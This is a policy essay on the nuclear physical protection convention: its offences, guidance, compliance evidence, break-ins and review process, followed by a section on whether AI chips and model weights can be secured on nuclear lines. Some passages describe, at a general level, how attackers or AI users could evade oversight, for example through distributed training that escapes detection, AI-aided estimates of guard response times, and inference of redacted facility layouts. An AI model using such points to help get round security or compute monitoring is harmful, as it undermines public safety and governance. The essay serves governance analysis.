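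The calculation fails for insiders like the Podolsk engineer, because the fence does not delay them. An insider may also be able to switch off several alarms at once. The alarms' failures are then no longer independent, and the real risk is higher than the multiplication gives. A site relies on vetting, careful weighing of its stock and radiation detectors at the exits to guard against insiders.

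A site can also need different protection against theft and sabotage. Spent fuel in a cooling pond is difficult to steal, but attackers who drained the pond could cause a serious release of radiation. The Annex II categories rank material mainly by its use in a bomb, so they are a poor guide to the danger from sabotage. Under Principle H, states should therefore consider the consequences of sabotage as well as theft.

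A design basis threat goes out of date as attackers acquire new tools. Nilsson doubts that a drone or unmanned vehicle could get through several checkpoints to a vital area, but she wants governments to examine how long it would take. She also warns that AI could help attackers estimate delay and response times. Designers compare these two times, and anyone who knew both could plan an attack around them. Sites therefore keep such figures secret under Principle L.

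### Offences, extradition and stolen material

Both versions of the convention require parties to make certain intentional acts crimes under their own law, with penalties that reflect how serious they are. The 1979 list includes:

- theft, robbery, embezzlement or fraud involving nuclear material;
- demanding nuclear material by threats or force;
- possessing, using or dispersing it without authority in a way that causes or is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial damage to property;
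- threatening to use it to cause such harm, or threatening to steal it in order to coerce a government or anyone else.

Attempting or taking part in the main offences is also a crime. The Amendment added the offences of smuggling across borders, attacking facilities, organising or directing others to commit an offence, and knowingly contributing to a group's crime. It also extended several offences to cover substantial damage to the environment.

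An attack on a facility, or interference with its operation, is an offence only if the person intends harm from radiation or knows it is likely. Acts that comply with the law of the facility's country are exempt. The parties intended this exemption for police, firefighters and operators doing their jobs, such as an operator who has to vent radioactive steam to save a reactor.

The list of offences has gaps. Someone who buys stolen uranium and stores it safely may not meet the test of likely harm, although prosecutors might charge him with taking part in the theft or with smuggling. Copying a site's security plans is not in itself an offence, even though Principle L requires states to protect such information.

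The convention tries to ensure that offenders cannot escape prosecution by going abroad. Suppose a Canadian steals plutonium in Japan and flies to Brazil. Japan has jurisdiction because the theft took place there, and Canada because the thief is its citizen. Brazil must make sure that he remains available, by detaining him if necessary, and must tell both governments. It must then either extradite him or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". If Brazil needed a treaty for extradition and had none with Japan, it could choose to rely on the convention. This arrangement suits countries that refuse to extradite their own citizens, but it does not guarantee a trial, because the prosecutors could decide that the evidence was too weak.

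The original convention did not stop a government from refusing extradition on the ground that the crime was political. Under the Amendment, a government may no longer refuse for that reason alone, but it may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is really meant to punish someone for their race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinion. The drafting group had not agreed on these rules by 2003. By the 2005 conference, UN members had adopted a separate convention against nuclear terrorism with very similar rules.

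When nuclear material disappears, the state concerned must as soon as possible tell other countries that appear to be affected. A party asked to help recover the material must cooperate "to the maximum feasible extent", subject to its national law, and parties must ensure that recovered material is returned. The Amendment extends cooperation to sabotage, but with a weaker duty. A party asked for help must promptly decide whether it can provide it and reply, and it may decline. No party has to share information if doing so would endanger its security. The nuclear terrorism convention has a fuller procedure for seized material, including for cases where no state will take it back.

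### Binding rules and IAEA guidance

The convention contains little detail on how to protect a vault. That detail is in an IAEA document that specialists call INFCIRC/225, after its number in the agency's series of information circulars. A panel of experts wrote the first version in 1972, before the convention existed. The current edition is Revision 5, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011). It is also No. 13 in the agency's Nuclear Security Series, which now has more than forty publications, some of them far more technical.

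INFCIRC/225 is not binding in itself. In 2001, the experts who recommended amending the convention agreed that the Amendment should not make INFCIRC/225 mandatory, or even require states to give it "due consideration". The amended preamble mentions only that international recommendations exist and can provide guidance, without naming any.

The recommendations can still become binding in other ways. DFAT's *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry, notes that some bilateral agreements prescribe INFCIRC/225 for the material they cover. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export controls, uses it as the standard of protection for certain nuclear exports. Many countries also refer to INFCIRC/225 in their own laws. A state that wants to buy nuclear fuel or equipment may therefore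 find it hard to ignore the recommendations, even though it never agreed to be bound by them.

Some of these agreements require compliance with all future revisions, while others name a particular one, so a new edition can immediately change the obligations of some countries but not others. Lackner (2025), in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, adds that many regulators follow the spirit of the document more than its wording. NSS No 13 lets regulators either prescribe measures, such as a particular type of fence, or set a required result, such as defeating the design basis threat. Countries with advanced nuclear programmes often prefer to set the result.

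The guidance is now old, and Lackner found that Revision 5 mentions cyber attack in only two places. She wants the IAEA to add computer security throughout the document, because a separate chapter might make it look optional. Others have called for much larger changes, but Lackner prefers a limited revision, partly because all member states have to agree and partly because national laws take time to catch up.

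The IAEA began reviewing the text in 2019. Its 2024 plan for Revision 6 allows for limited additions on computer security, insiders and emerging threats. Governments would comment in 2027, and the agency would publish the revision in the second quarter of 2029. On that schedule, Revision 5 will have been the standard for eighteen years.

### Military material and armed forces

The original convention covered only material "used for peaceful purposes". The Amendment explicitly excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility containing such material. The reason given in the preamble is that the state possessing this material is responsible for protecting it, on the understanding that it does so stringently. The experts who prepared the Amendment listed military material and facilities among the subjects it should not cover.

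This leaves out most of the material that a bomb maker would want. By most estimates, around four-fifths of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is in military or other non-civilian programmes. The exclusion is also lopsided, because a country with one research reactor takes on treaty duties for its fuel while a nuclear power takes on none for its weapons stockpile. The convention does not provide for inspections even of civilian sites, so covering military material would not have required states to open their weapons stores to foreigners, which they have fair reason to refuse on grounds of secrecy. Common standards were conceivable too, since the IAEA describes Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225, from 1999, as guidance for material "whether peaceful or military", though states accepted only advice on this subject and not an obligation.

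The nuclear terrorism convention fills part of the gap, because its offences also cover military material. It criminalises theft of this material but does not set a binding standard for protecting it.

A separate exclusion covers military activities. The convention does not govern the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, which fall under the laws of war. It also excludes the official duties of a state's military at other times, "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of international law". This exclusion was among the most disputed parts of the negotiations. Supporters argued that it only settled which body of law applies, but opponents feared that it would leave some military activities under no rules at all. The same dispute had delayed the nuclear terrorism convention, and a Commonwealth Secretariat guide to the counter-terrorism treaties had warned that it might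 prevent states from ever concluding that convention.

At the 2005 conference Mexico objected to the word "inasmuch", which in English can mean either "to the extent that" or "because". The difference would matter if a peacetime military exercise cut the power to a reactor and no other rule of international law covered the exercise. The convention could still apply under the first meaning but not under the second, which assumes that other law governs everything the military does. Mexico accepted the wording on the basis of the Spanish text, which is equally authentic, so the English ambiguity remains.

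States accepted the exclusion only after China proposed adding that nothing in the convention authorises the use or threat of force against peaceful nuclear sites. Another clause leaves open prosecution under other laws. Neither provision makes a wartime attack by soldiers an offence under the convention. When Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant in March 2022, the laws of war governed their conduct. The convention required Ukraine to protect the plant, but Ukraine could not do so while a foreign army held it.

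## Protection without compulsory inspection: how compliance is judged

A safeguards inspector can measure a state's plutonium, but the physical protection convention gives nobody the right to check the lock on the door. Anyone who wants to know how well a party guards its material has six sources to go on, and the party itself supplies much of what is in them:

| Source | Who supplies the information | Who sees it |
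|---|---|---|
| Reports of national laws | The party | The IAEA Director General, who passes them to the other parties |
| Contact points | The party | The other parties |
| Review conferences | The parties | Participants; most national statements stay unpublished |
| Advisory missions (IPPAS) | Foreign experts whom the party has invited | The host government; the public gets a press release |
| Incident and Trafficking Database | Participating states | Participating states; the public gets an annual fact sheet |
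| NTI Nuclear Security Index | Researchers using public information | Everyone |

### Laws and contact points

Article 14 requires parties to the amended convention to send the depositary their laws. By July 2023, 73 of the 131 parties had done so, according to NTI's *Strengthen Legal Frameworks to Support Nuclear Security Globally* (2023). That was twice as many as at the end of 2019, but the other 58 (44%) had still not complied, although doing so involves little more than sending some documents to Vienna. The IAEA's General Conference reminded all parties of this duty in 2023. In 2024 it repeated the reminder and added the words "without further delay", according to the IAEA.

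Many parties have no nuclear sites, and their officials may see little point in writing a report, so a missing report does not prove neglect. NTI treats submission as a demonstration that a party is implementing the treaty. That seems too generous, because a government can submit excellent regulations and still have poor protection if its guards ignore them.

The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2022) asked survey participants what had changed in states that joined the Amendment. Three quarters said that the budget of their national authority had not grown as a result. Three states needed money for new staff and one for consultants, and five participants mentioned the cost of training. The limited effect on budgets could mean that the Amendment demands little, that governments made their improvements before joining, or that they had little material to guard. The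 answers don't distinguish between these explanations.

Each party must also name a central authority and a contact point for physical protection, so that officials know whom to call if material disappears. The contact officials meet about once a year in Vienna to share experience, and held their tenth meeting in November 2024. A list of contacts could save hours in an emergency, but it does not show how well anyone guards a site.

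### Missions by invitation

The International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) gives outsiders their closest look at a country's nuclear security. A government asks for a mission, and the IAEA assembles a team of specialists from other countries. For about two weeks they study the host's laws, question its officials and visit one or more sites. They compare what they find with the convention and the agency's guidance, then give the government confidential recommendations.

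The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. By the hundredth mission, in Zambia, teams had visited 60 countries, according to the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service*. Some of those visits covered only hospitals and factories with radioactive sources, so the figure overstates how many countries have let a team into a nuclear site.

Pakistan hosted the 112th mission from 28 September to 9 October 2026. The seven-member team reviewed Pakistan's laws and visited one facility, a civil power reactor in Karachi that shut down permanently in 2021 and still stores spent fuel. The team called the country's security regime "robust" and found that Pakistan had implemented it appropriately "at the facility visited". The text of Rediff's *IAEA clean chit for Pakistan's nuclear weapons* (2026) contradicts its headline, because the team did not assess Pakistan's nuclear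 weapons.

The public learns little about what a team thinks is wrong. After a mission to Bangladesh in December 2025, Nuclear Engineering International reported that parts of the regulatory framework were in "early stages of implementation" and that the country needed to build up its workforce. That is unusually frank for a mission announcement, but a reader still can't tell whether the experts were worried about gaps in regulation or in physical protection such as fencing. The IAEA has a good reason to be discreet, since a government that expects public criticism may not invite a team at all, but this discretion also makes praise in a press release weak evidence of good security.

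A follow-up mission can check whether the host took the advice. France invited one in 2018 to review its response to the 2011 recommendations. Bangladesh's second mission came sixteen years after its first. The convention does not require parties to request either an initial mission or a follow-up.

### What the incident figures measure

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database records cases in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside proper control. Its 145 participating states report voluntarily. They had reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency sorts them by intent:

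| Connection with trafficking or malicious use | Share of incidents, 1993–2025 |
|---|---|
| Confirmed or likely | 8% (359 incidents) |
| Undetermined | 24% |
| Confirmed or likely absent | 68% |

Only about 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the others involved radioactive sources, such as a capsule that someone had thrown out with scrap metal, or contaminated goods. Over the past decade nearly 70% of reported thefts happened during authorised transport, and in more than half of those cases the authorities have not recovered the material. These thefts are weak evidence against the convention, even though it began as a transport treaty, because most of the missing items are sources used in medicine and industry, which it does not cover.

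The annual totals are easy to misread. States reported 147 incidents in 2024 and 236 in 2025, an increase of 61%. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) gives the IAEA's explanation that states had reported some cases retrospectively. The 2025 reports came from only 34 states. The other 111 may have had no incidents, failed to detect them or chosen not to report them. A country with better detectors may also report more incidents than a neighbour with worse security.

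Large seizures are a better guide, because governments rarely keep quiet about them. Most seizures of material that might be usable in a weapon have involved grams, and the last to involve kilograms was in 1994. This is encouraging, but it does not rule out a theft that nobody has discovered, and the agency says it does not know how many illicit sales have succeeded.

### Scoring countries from the outside

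NTI has published its Nuclear Security Index since 2012. The research firm Economist Impact gathers the data from laws, official reports, news and interviews with experts. Governments of countries with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities can comment on the preliminary results. The sixth edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), ranks 22 countries on how well they protect weapons-usable material against theft. A separate ranking covers protection against sabotage in 46 countries and Taiwan.

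In 2023 the median score of the countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points, the first decline in the history of the NTI index. Eleven of them scored lower than in 2020 on "international assurances", which scores governments on showing others that their security is sound. NTI also lists eight countries that had increased their stocks of weapons-usable material: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom.

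Part of the decline that NTI describes as nuclear security "regressing" reflects governments disclosing less. A country that stops publishing information or inviting visitors can lose points even if its physical security hasn't changed. The loss of openness still matters because it gives outsiders less reason for confidence. Economist Impact cannot see classified test results, so the index measures rules and policies better than performance.

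### Two break-ins

In November 2007 four armed men got through the electrified fence of the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria, where South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. They reached the emergency control centre and shot an officer, who survived. A second group exchanged fire with guards elsewhere on the perimeter. The four men left after about 45 minutes on the site, and both groups escaped. Neither group reached the uranium, and nobody has established what they wanted.

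At the time of the 2007 break-in, only the original convention was in force, and it set no level of protection for material in domestic storage. South Africa accepted the Amendment in February 2024, more than sixteen years later. Had the Amendment applied in 2007, South Africa would have had a duty to provide several layers of protection and check that they worked, and the break-in would have been strong evidence that it had failed in that duty. But no procedure under the treaty would have exposed the weakness beforehand. IAEA experts examined the site in January 2008 because South Africa invited them.

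The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for American weapons, had far more protection. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the wall of the main uranium store, where they painted slogans and splashed blood. The alarms went off, but the guards were used to false alarms and some cameras had been broken for months, so they were slow to find out what had happened. The US Energy Department's inspector general blamed poor maintenance and an inept response. In the calculation that designers use, detection had worked, but assessing the alarm took far too long.

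The United States had not yet ratified the Amendment, which would not have covered a military site anyway. US rules were already much stricter than the treaty, and the site had a design basis threat, an armed guard force and a new, heavily fortified store. Another written requirement would probably have changed nothing. Regular exercises with mock attackers, and managers who insisted on quick repairs, would have been more useful. A foreign inspector might have noticed the broken cameras, but only by visiting during the months when they were out of order.

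These cases suggest that the convention helps most where national law is weak. It gives officials a reason to ask parliament for a regulator with proper powers, and other governments a standard to cite when they complain. In a country that already has demanding rules, security depends on whether people follow them consistently, which the convention's reporting system cannot detect.

### Why the treaty cannot take all the credit

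The IAEA reports a long-term decline in incidents involving nuclear material. Trafficking cases of all kinds also trended downward after a peak in 2006, according to Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. The timing makes it hard to credit the convention, since the last kilogram-scale seizure came 22 years before the Amendment took effect.

American aid to the former Soviet Union is a strong rival explanation. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia worked together to secure, and in some cases remove, weapons-usable material left in former Soviet territory. The aid paid for fences, detectors and the shipment of fuel out of vulnerable sites, none of which depended on a new treaty. The IAEA associates the trends in its database with changes in detection, reporting and international cooperation.

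President Barack Obama began the Nuclear Security Summits in Washington in 2010, and leaders met again in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. Governments made specific promises, such as giving up a stock of highly enriched uranium, and reported on them at the next summit. This put pressure on officials to make progress, because few want to tell their head of government that there is none to announce.

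The number of countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material fell quickly in those years. NTI counted 32 in its first index in 2012 and 25 in January 2014. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Austria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Mexico, Sweden, Ukraine and Vietnam had removed all or most of their stocks. By 2023 the total was 22. Most of the reduction therefore came before the Amendment entered into force in May 2016, and the convention does not require any party to give up material.

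The years since 2016 offer a rough test of whether the binding duty improves security. The last summit ended about a month before the Amendment entered into force, so the duty took effect just as the pressure from heads of government stopped. If the duty had been driving improvement, progress should have continued. Instead it slowed, and in 2023 the median score fell. Neakrase observes that senior officials have paid less attention to nuclear security since the summits, as climate change, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine took priority. The test is rough because those events might have lowered the scores with or without a treaty.

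The effects of the treaty and the summits are also hard to separate, because leaders used the summits to push for ratification. Comparing thefts in countries that joined early and late wouldn't settle the question either, because there are too few serious cases, with no known seizure of kilogram quantities since 1994. The convention has plausibly helped by making theft a crime almost everywhere and giving regulators a legal basis, but nobody has measured how much.

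### The 2022 review conference and the war in Ukraine

More than 100 countries took part in the first review of the amended convention, which opened in Vienna on 28 March 2022. Russian troops had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant earlier that month and were still occupying the Chernobyl site. On the opening day the American representative, Bonnie Jenkins, condemned Russia's conduct at Ukraine's nuclear facilities as "brazen and irresponsible", according to NTI. Russia rejected such charges and said its forces were keeping the plants safe.

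The conference still reached consensus. Neakrase describes its outcome document as comprehensive and arranged by theme, unlike the short text from the first review of the original convention. Delegates had negotiated the new document at length. They also let states describe their own experience instead of going through the treaty article by article, which she says led to a better discussion.

Under Article 16, a review conference judges whether the convention is still adequate "in light of the then prevailing situation". The United States declared that it was. Another government said that the parties needed neither new amendments nor "broad interpretations" of the existing text. Outsiders can learn little more about how individual parties judged their own performance. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese project that tracks nuclear policy, found information from the conference on national implementation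 only for China and the United States, and had to rely on speeches at the IAEA's General Conference for the rest.

The system works badly when two parties dispute control of a plant, as at Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine still has the treaty duty there, but Russia holds the site and has claimed it as federal property since October 2022, a claim with almost no international support. An advisory mission needs an invitation from the government responsible for the site and the cooperation of whoever controls it. Even if Russia had been found to have endangered the plant, the exclusion for armed forces in wartime would have applied.

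Outsiders know about the plant mostly from IAEA staff who have been stationed there since September 2022. Their presence depends on consent from both sides and has no basis in the convention. They have given governments a more continuous view than any IPPAS team could, although Russia has at times kept them out of parts of the site.

The war has also exposed a gap in the agency's guidance, which covers thieves and saboteurs but not armies. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) says that its staff were still collecting lessons on how sites can apply safety standards and security guidance during armed conflict. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), repeated the EU's request for a paper on the subject, four years after the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. By June 2026 Rafael Grossi was also warning about nuclear sites in Iran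 and the Gulf.

### National responsibility and its critics

The IAEA's 2025 report says that responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely" with each state. Supporters of this principle can point out that only a government commands the police, courts and soldiers who would respond to an attack. An international inspector could criticise a guard force but not reinforce it, and after a theft a minister might use a favourable inspection report as an excuse.

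Critics reply that one country's carelessness may harm others. A gang could steal plutonium in one state and use it in another, so a government that considers only its own citizens may spend too little on protection. Other countries clearly have an interest in that protection, but this may not give them a right to inspect it. A government that wants stronger guarantees can already demand them as a condition of selling nuclear fuel or equipment.

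Secrecy is the harder objection, because a list of a site's weaknesses is valuable to anyone planning to attack it. The convention lets a party withhold such information. The text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) also requires parties to keep confidential any information they receive in confidence, and to take steps to protect any they pass in confidence to international organisations.

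AI may strengthen the case for secrecy. Experts whom Case Lackner and Kara consulted worried that an AI model could combine licensing applications, environmental assessments and satellite images to infer a facility's layout, and perhaps fill in redacted passages. Documents about one plant could also expose another of the same design. Some of the experts doubted how much the newest models add, since older software can also search large amounts of data. Still, regulators now have to consider what a detail could reveal when combined with others.

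But governments do let selected foreigners see sensitive sites. Bangladesh received experts from Russia and the United States, and the team that visited Pakistan included specialists from China, Russia, Romania and Slovakia. In 2024 the United States invited a nine-person team, which visited a reactor facility at Sandia National Laboratories (IAEA 2024). Secrecy is therefore a good reason not to publish the findings, but a weaker reason to refuse a visit. These examples don't show that governments would let visitors they had not chosen into sites they had not offered.

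The Convention on Nuclear Safety goes further by requiring its parties to submit national reports and accept peer review, as Hiroshima for Peace notes. Advocates of stronger assurance could reasonably ask for something similar on security. But a security review would have to keep much more of its content confidential, because publishing a gap in a fence may attract a thief, while an earthquake is no more likely after a faulty valve is made public.

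Cost is another obstacle. The IAEA completed five IPPAS missions in the year to June 2025. At that rate, it would need almost 28 years to visit each of the 138 parties to the Amendment once. If only the 46 countries in NTI's sabotage ranking had to host missions, five a year would be enough to visit each country once a decade. That seems affordable, although the EU says that parts of the agency's security programme already have a significant funding shortfall, and countries with only radioactive sources would still want missions.

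### What NTI wants from the 2027 conference

Neakrase's proposals for the April 2027 conference are much more modest than compulsory missions. She says the review should not become "a formal reporting or assessment exercise". She wants more governments to volunteer more information, and she wants the conference to be useful enough that they keep coming.

She suggests that national statements cover the steps a party has taken, its new commitments and what it has learned from security incidents. A party could use its statement to report that it has finally submitted its laws, or to ask for an IPPAS mission. Groups of states could also make joint promises, as they did at the summits. Some of those promises survive as IAEA circulars, including ones on insider threats and transport security. She would use the conference to recruit more signatories to them.

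On adequacy, Neakrase wants the parties to treat the convention as "evergreen". Because the text names no particular method of attack, a party can update its protection against drones, cyber attacks or misuse of AI without waiting for another amendment. This is attractive because the last amendment took eleven years. But some parties want the review to keep to a narrow meaning of "physical protection", and they can argue they never agreed to the wider duties others now read into the text. A broad reading also leaves those duties vague, which makes a breach harder to identify.

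She would add a session on current threats, with an open half that campaign groups and industry could attend and a sensitive half for governments only. This addresses the worry about secrecy with few drawbacks, but a government would still not learn from the session whether its neighbour's description of its own security was true.

The proposals are weakest on this point. A party with poor security can make a fine national statement, and under Neakrase's plan nobody would check it. She would presumably reply that states which oppose even a broad discussion will not accept an audit, and that a failed attempt to impose one could lose the parties the regular conferences they have. That is probably right about 2027, but it is less convincing as a long-term position, because a group of willing states could promise now to host a mission every ten years and publish the date of each one, while keeping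 the findings confidential. They would not need an amendment or everyone's consent.

Even the modest version may fail. Ministers at the IAEA's 2024 nuclear security conference could not agree on a nearly finished joint declaration. Neakrase advises the parties to decide in advance what they will do in 2027 if they cannot reach consensus.

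## Are AI chips and model weights enough like nuclear material?

Calls to secure AI on nuclear lines rest on an argument from analogy. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs a scarce physical input.
2. Governments can locate that input and count it.
3. Guarding it limits who can build or use such systems.
4. States can accept outside checks without losing secrets they cannot afford to lose.

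Nuclear material meets all four conditions fairly well. An AI treaty with inspectors would need all four too. A treaty modelled on the physical protection convention could do without outside checks, since that convention has no compulsory inspection, but it would achieve little if guarding the input did not stop anyone.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) defends the analogy at length. It compares training a model to enriching uranium, because both depend on an input that is hard to produce and on large plants that are hard to hide. The comparison is useful, although a chip is closer to a centrifuge than to uranium, because it does the processing and can be reused. By contrast, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium.

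### A supply chain with very few companies

Advanced chips are scarce because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates production and relies on machines from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. Chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the hardware. Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compares the chip supply chain with the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three companies capable of them.

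Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Belfield thinks a basic register of chips could start with reports from just six companies.

AI Frontiers contrasts this with nuclear technology, which it describes as depending on finite raw materials found in a few places. That description is slightly wrong. Uranium is plentiful, but enriched uranium and separated plutonium are scarce because few plants can make them. Advanced chips are scarce for the same reason.

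The article argues more convincingly that the concentration may not last, since export controls give China a strong reason to build its own industry. For now, China is far behind in volume. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's. Fast memory is one bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a more optimistic assessment that Chinese chips are approaching parity with recent Western designs. Both could be roughly right, because a country can design a good chip and still be unable to make millions of them.

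China's shortage also depends on American export rules, which can change much faster than a supply chain. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Chips also go out of date much faster than plutonium. Belfield argues that nobody can usefully stockpile them, because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A state that loses access to new chips therefore falls behind even if it keeps the chips it has.

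### Measuring a data centre from above

The largest sites are easy to find. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, draws 1,246 megawatts and holds the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit for adding up different chips.)

Analysts can also estimate a site's power and computing capacity without visiting it, as Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does for a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Satellite images show builders clearing the land in October 2023. The analysts then tracked the cooling equipment, because AI chips give off a lot of heat. They judged that a building had opened when it was structurally complete and coloured smears in the images showed the fans turning, and in one case they also saw cars parked outside. They estimated the power supply from a model of the cooling equipment, and the computing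 capacity from company statements and the likely type of chip. By August 2026 they put the site at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

In November 2025 Epoch AI's public database covered 13 large American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity (*AI data centers*). This growth suggests that much of the remaining 56% is missing because Epoch AI has not yet mapped it, rather than because its owners have hidden it. A government with its own satellites and informants could presumably find more of it.

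A picture of a data centre's cooling tower doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Ansari notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and nobody has published a false-alarm rate for using them to detect training. Software that also uses data on network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody was trying to disguise the training in those tests.

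### Chips that went missing

Small shipments of chips are much harder to track than buildings. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered smuggling small and insignificant. CNAS, a Washington think tank, then estimated in 2025 that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

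Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each probably sold. The results, 530,000 and 700,000, are reassuringly close, but both calculations involve a lot of guesswork. The share of smuggling that is detected could be from 10% to 80%, and the central guess of 25% is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The final range therefore runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

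One case closely resembles nuclear material accounting. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is similar to what nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for", and like missing plutonium, it does not prove theft. In a separate case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that was sending them on to China.

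Chipmaking equipment is smuggled too. Fortune (2026) reported that in the year to May 2026, US authorities announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China. More than half came from Applied Materials, which had shipped equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

These figures suggest that chips are not yet under control, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that governments could count them. An AI chip is ordinary merchandise once someone has bought it, and no international register records where it goes. Selling a smuggled chip is not illegal in China, so the police there have no reason to seize it. Under the same conditions, plutonium would probably go missing more often than it does now.

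The smuggled chips would fill about eight data centres the size of Horinger, which satellites could find. If the chips were scattered among hundreds of server rooms, they would be almost invisible, but their owners would struggle to use them together for a large training run.

### The amount that counts as dangerous keeps falling

Engineering can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb only to a limit set by physics. There is no known equivalent limit on the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability, and better methods reduce that amount every year.

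Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today, and that better methods halve this number every year. Training it would then take 3,125 chips after five years and about 98 after ten. The rate is invented, but even supporters of chip controls accept that the number falls over time.

Meanwhile, the computing that goes into the largest models has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. The newest models therefore stay out of reach for almost everyone, while older abilities become cheap. Chips could remain a bottleneck for many years if only the most advanced model at any moment is dangerous. But if the danger is a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the bottleneck disappears once enough people can afford that ability.

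Developers can also take shortcuts. They can train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use it to train a smaller model that falls below any reporting limit. They can adapt an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train the original. Or they can let a finished model work longer on each answer, which can improve its results with no further training.

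Spreading training across sites could make it harder to detect. Developers normally put all the chips for a training run in one place because the chips need fast connections to each other. Newer methods let groups of chips work separately and compare results only occasionally. The groups training a model called INTELLECT-1 did so every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds.

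Such models are still small. By the rule of thumb used in the 200-billion-number example, training one of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, 1/200 of the compute in that example. Ansari says it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the leading models, but warns that if it does, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if spread-out training or more efficient methods advanced far enough.

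### A stolen file leaves no gap in the accounts

Nuclear accounting finds a theft because the thief's gain is the owner's loss. Model weights do not behave like this. Take the inspectors' formula, and suppose a company has one copy of its weights in January, receives none, ships none and has one in December:

(1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0

Stocktaking would find nothing missing whether or not someone copied the file in June, so it cannot reveal the theft. The company may find a trace in its network logs, if the thief did not erase it.

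Recovery fails for the same reason. A government that recovers 2 kg of stolen plutonium has taken it away from the thief, but police who seize a drive of stolen weights cannot know how many other copies exist. Paul Scharre of CNAS said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that one person leaking a model is enough.

Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible software by arguing that governments can monitor the enormous amounts of equipment and electricity needed to train a model, though he agrees that the trained model itself is intangible. He projects that the largest training run in 2030 could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts. This is a good answer to worries about secret training runs, but monitoring training doesn't help after a theft, because the stolen model is already trained.

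A thief would still need chips to run the model, but perhaps not many. The 400 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would fit in the memory of a single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. The thief would need a large data centre to offer the model to millions of customers, but perhaps not to plan a few cyberattacks with it. The thief could also rent the chips. US rules generally let Chinese customers use data centres abroad, subject to some restrictions, so controlling where chips are located does not determine who uses them.

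Weights are worth guarding against theft, perhaps even more than plutonium is, because a theft cannot be undone. But an inventory check would not show treaty inspectors whether the weights had been well guarded.

### Models that anyone can download

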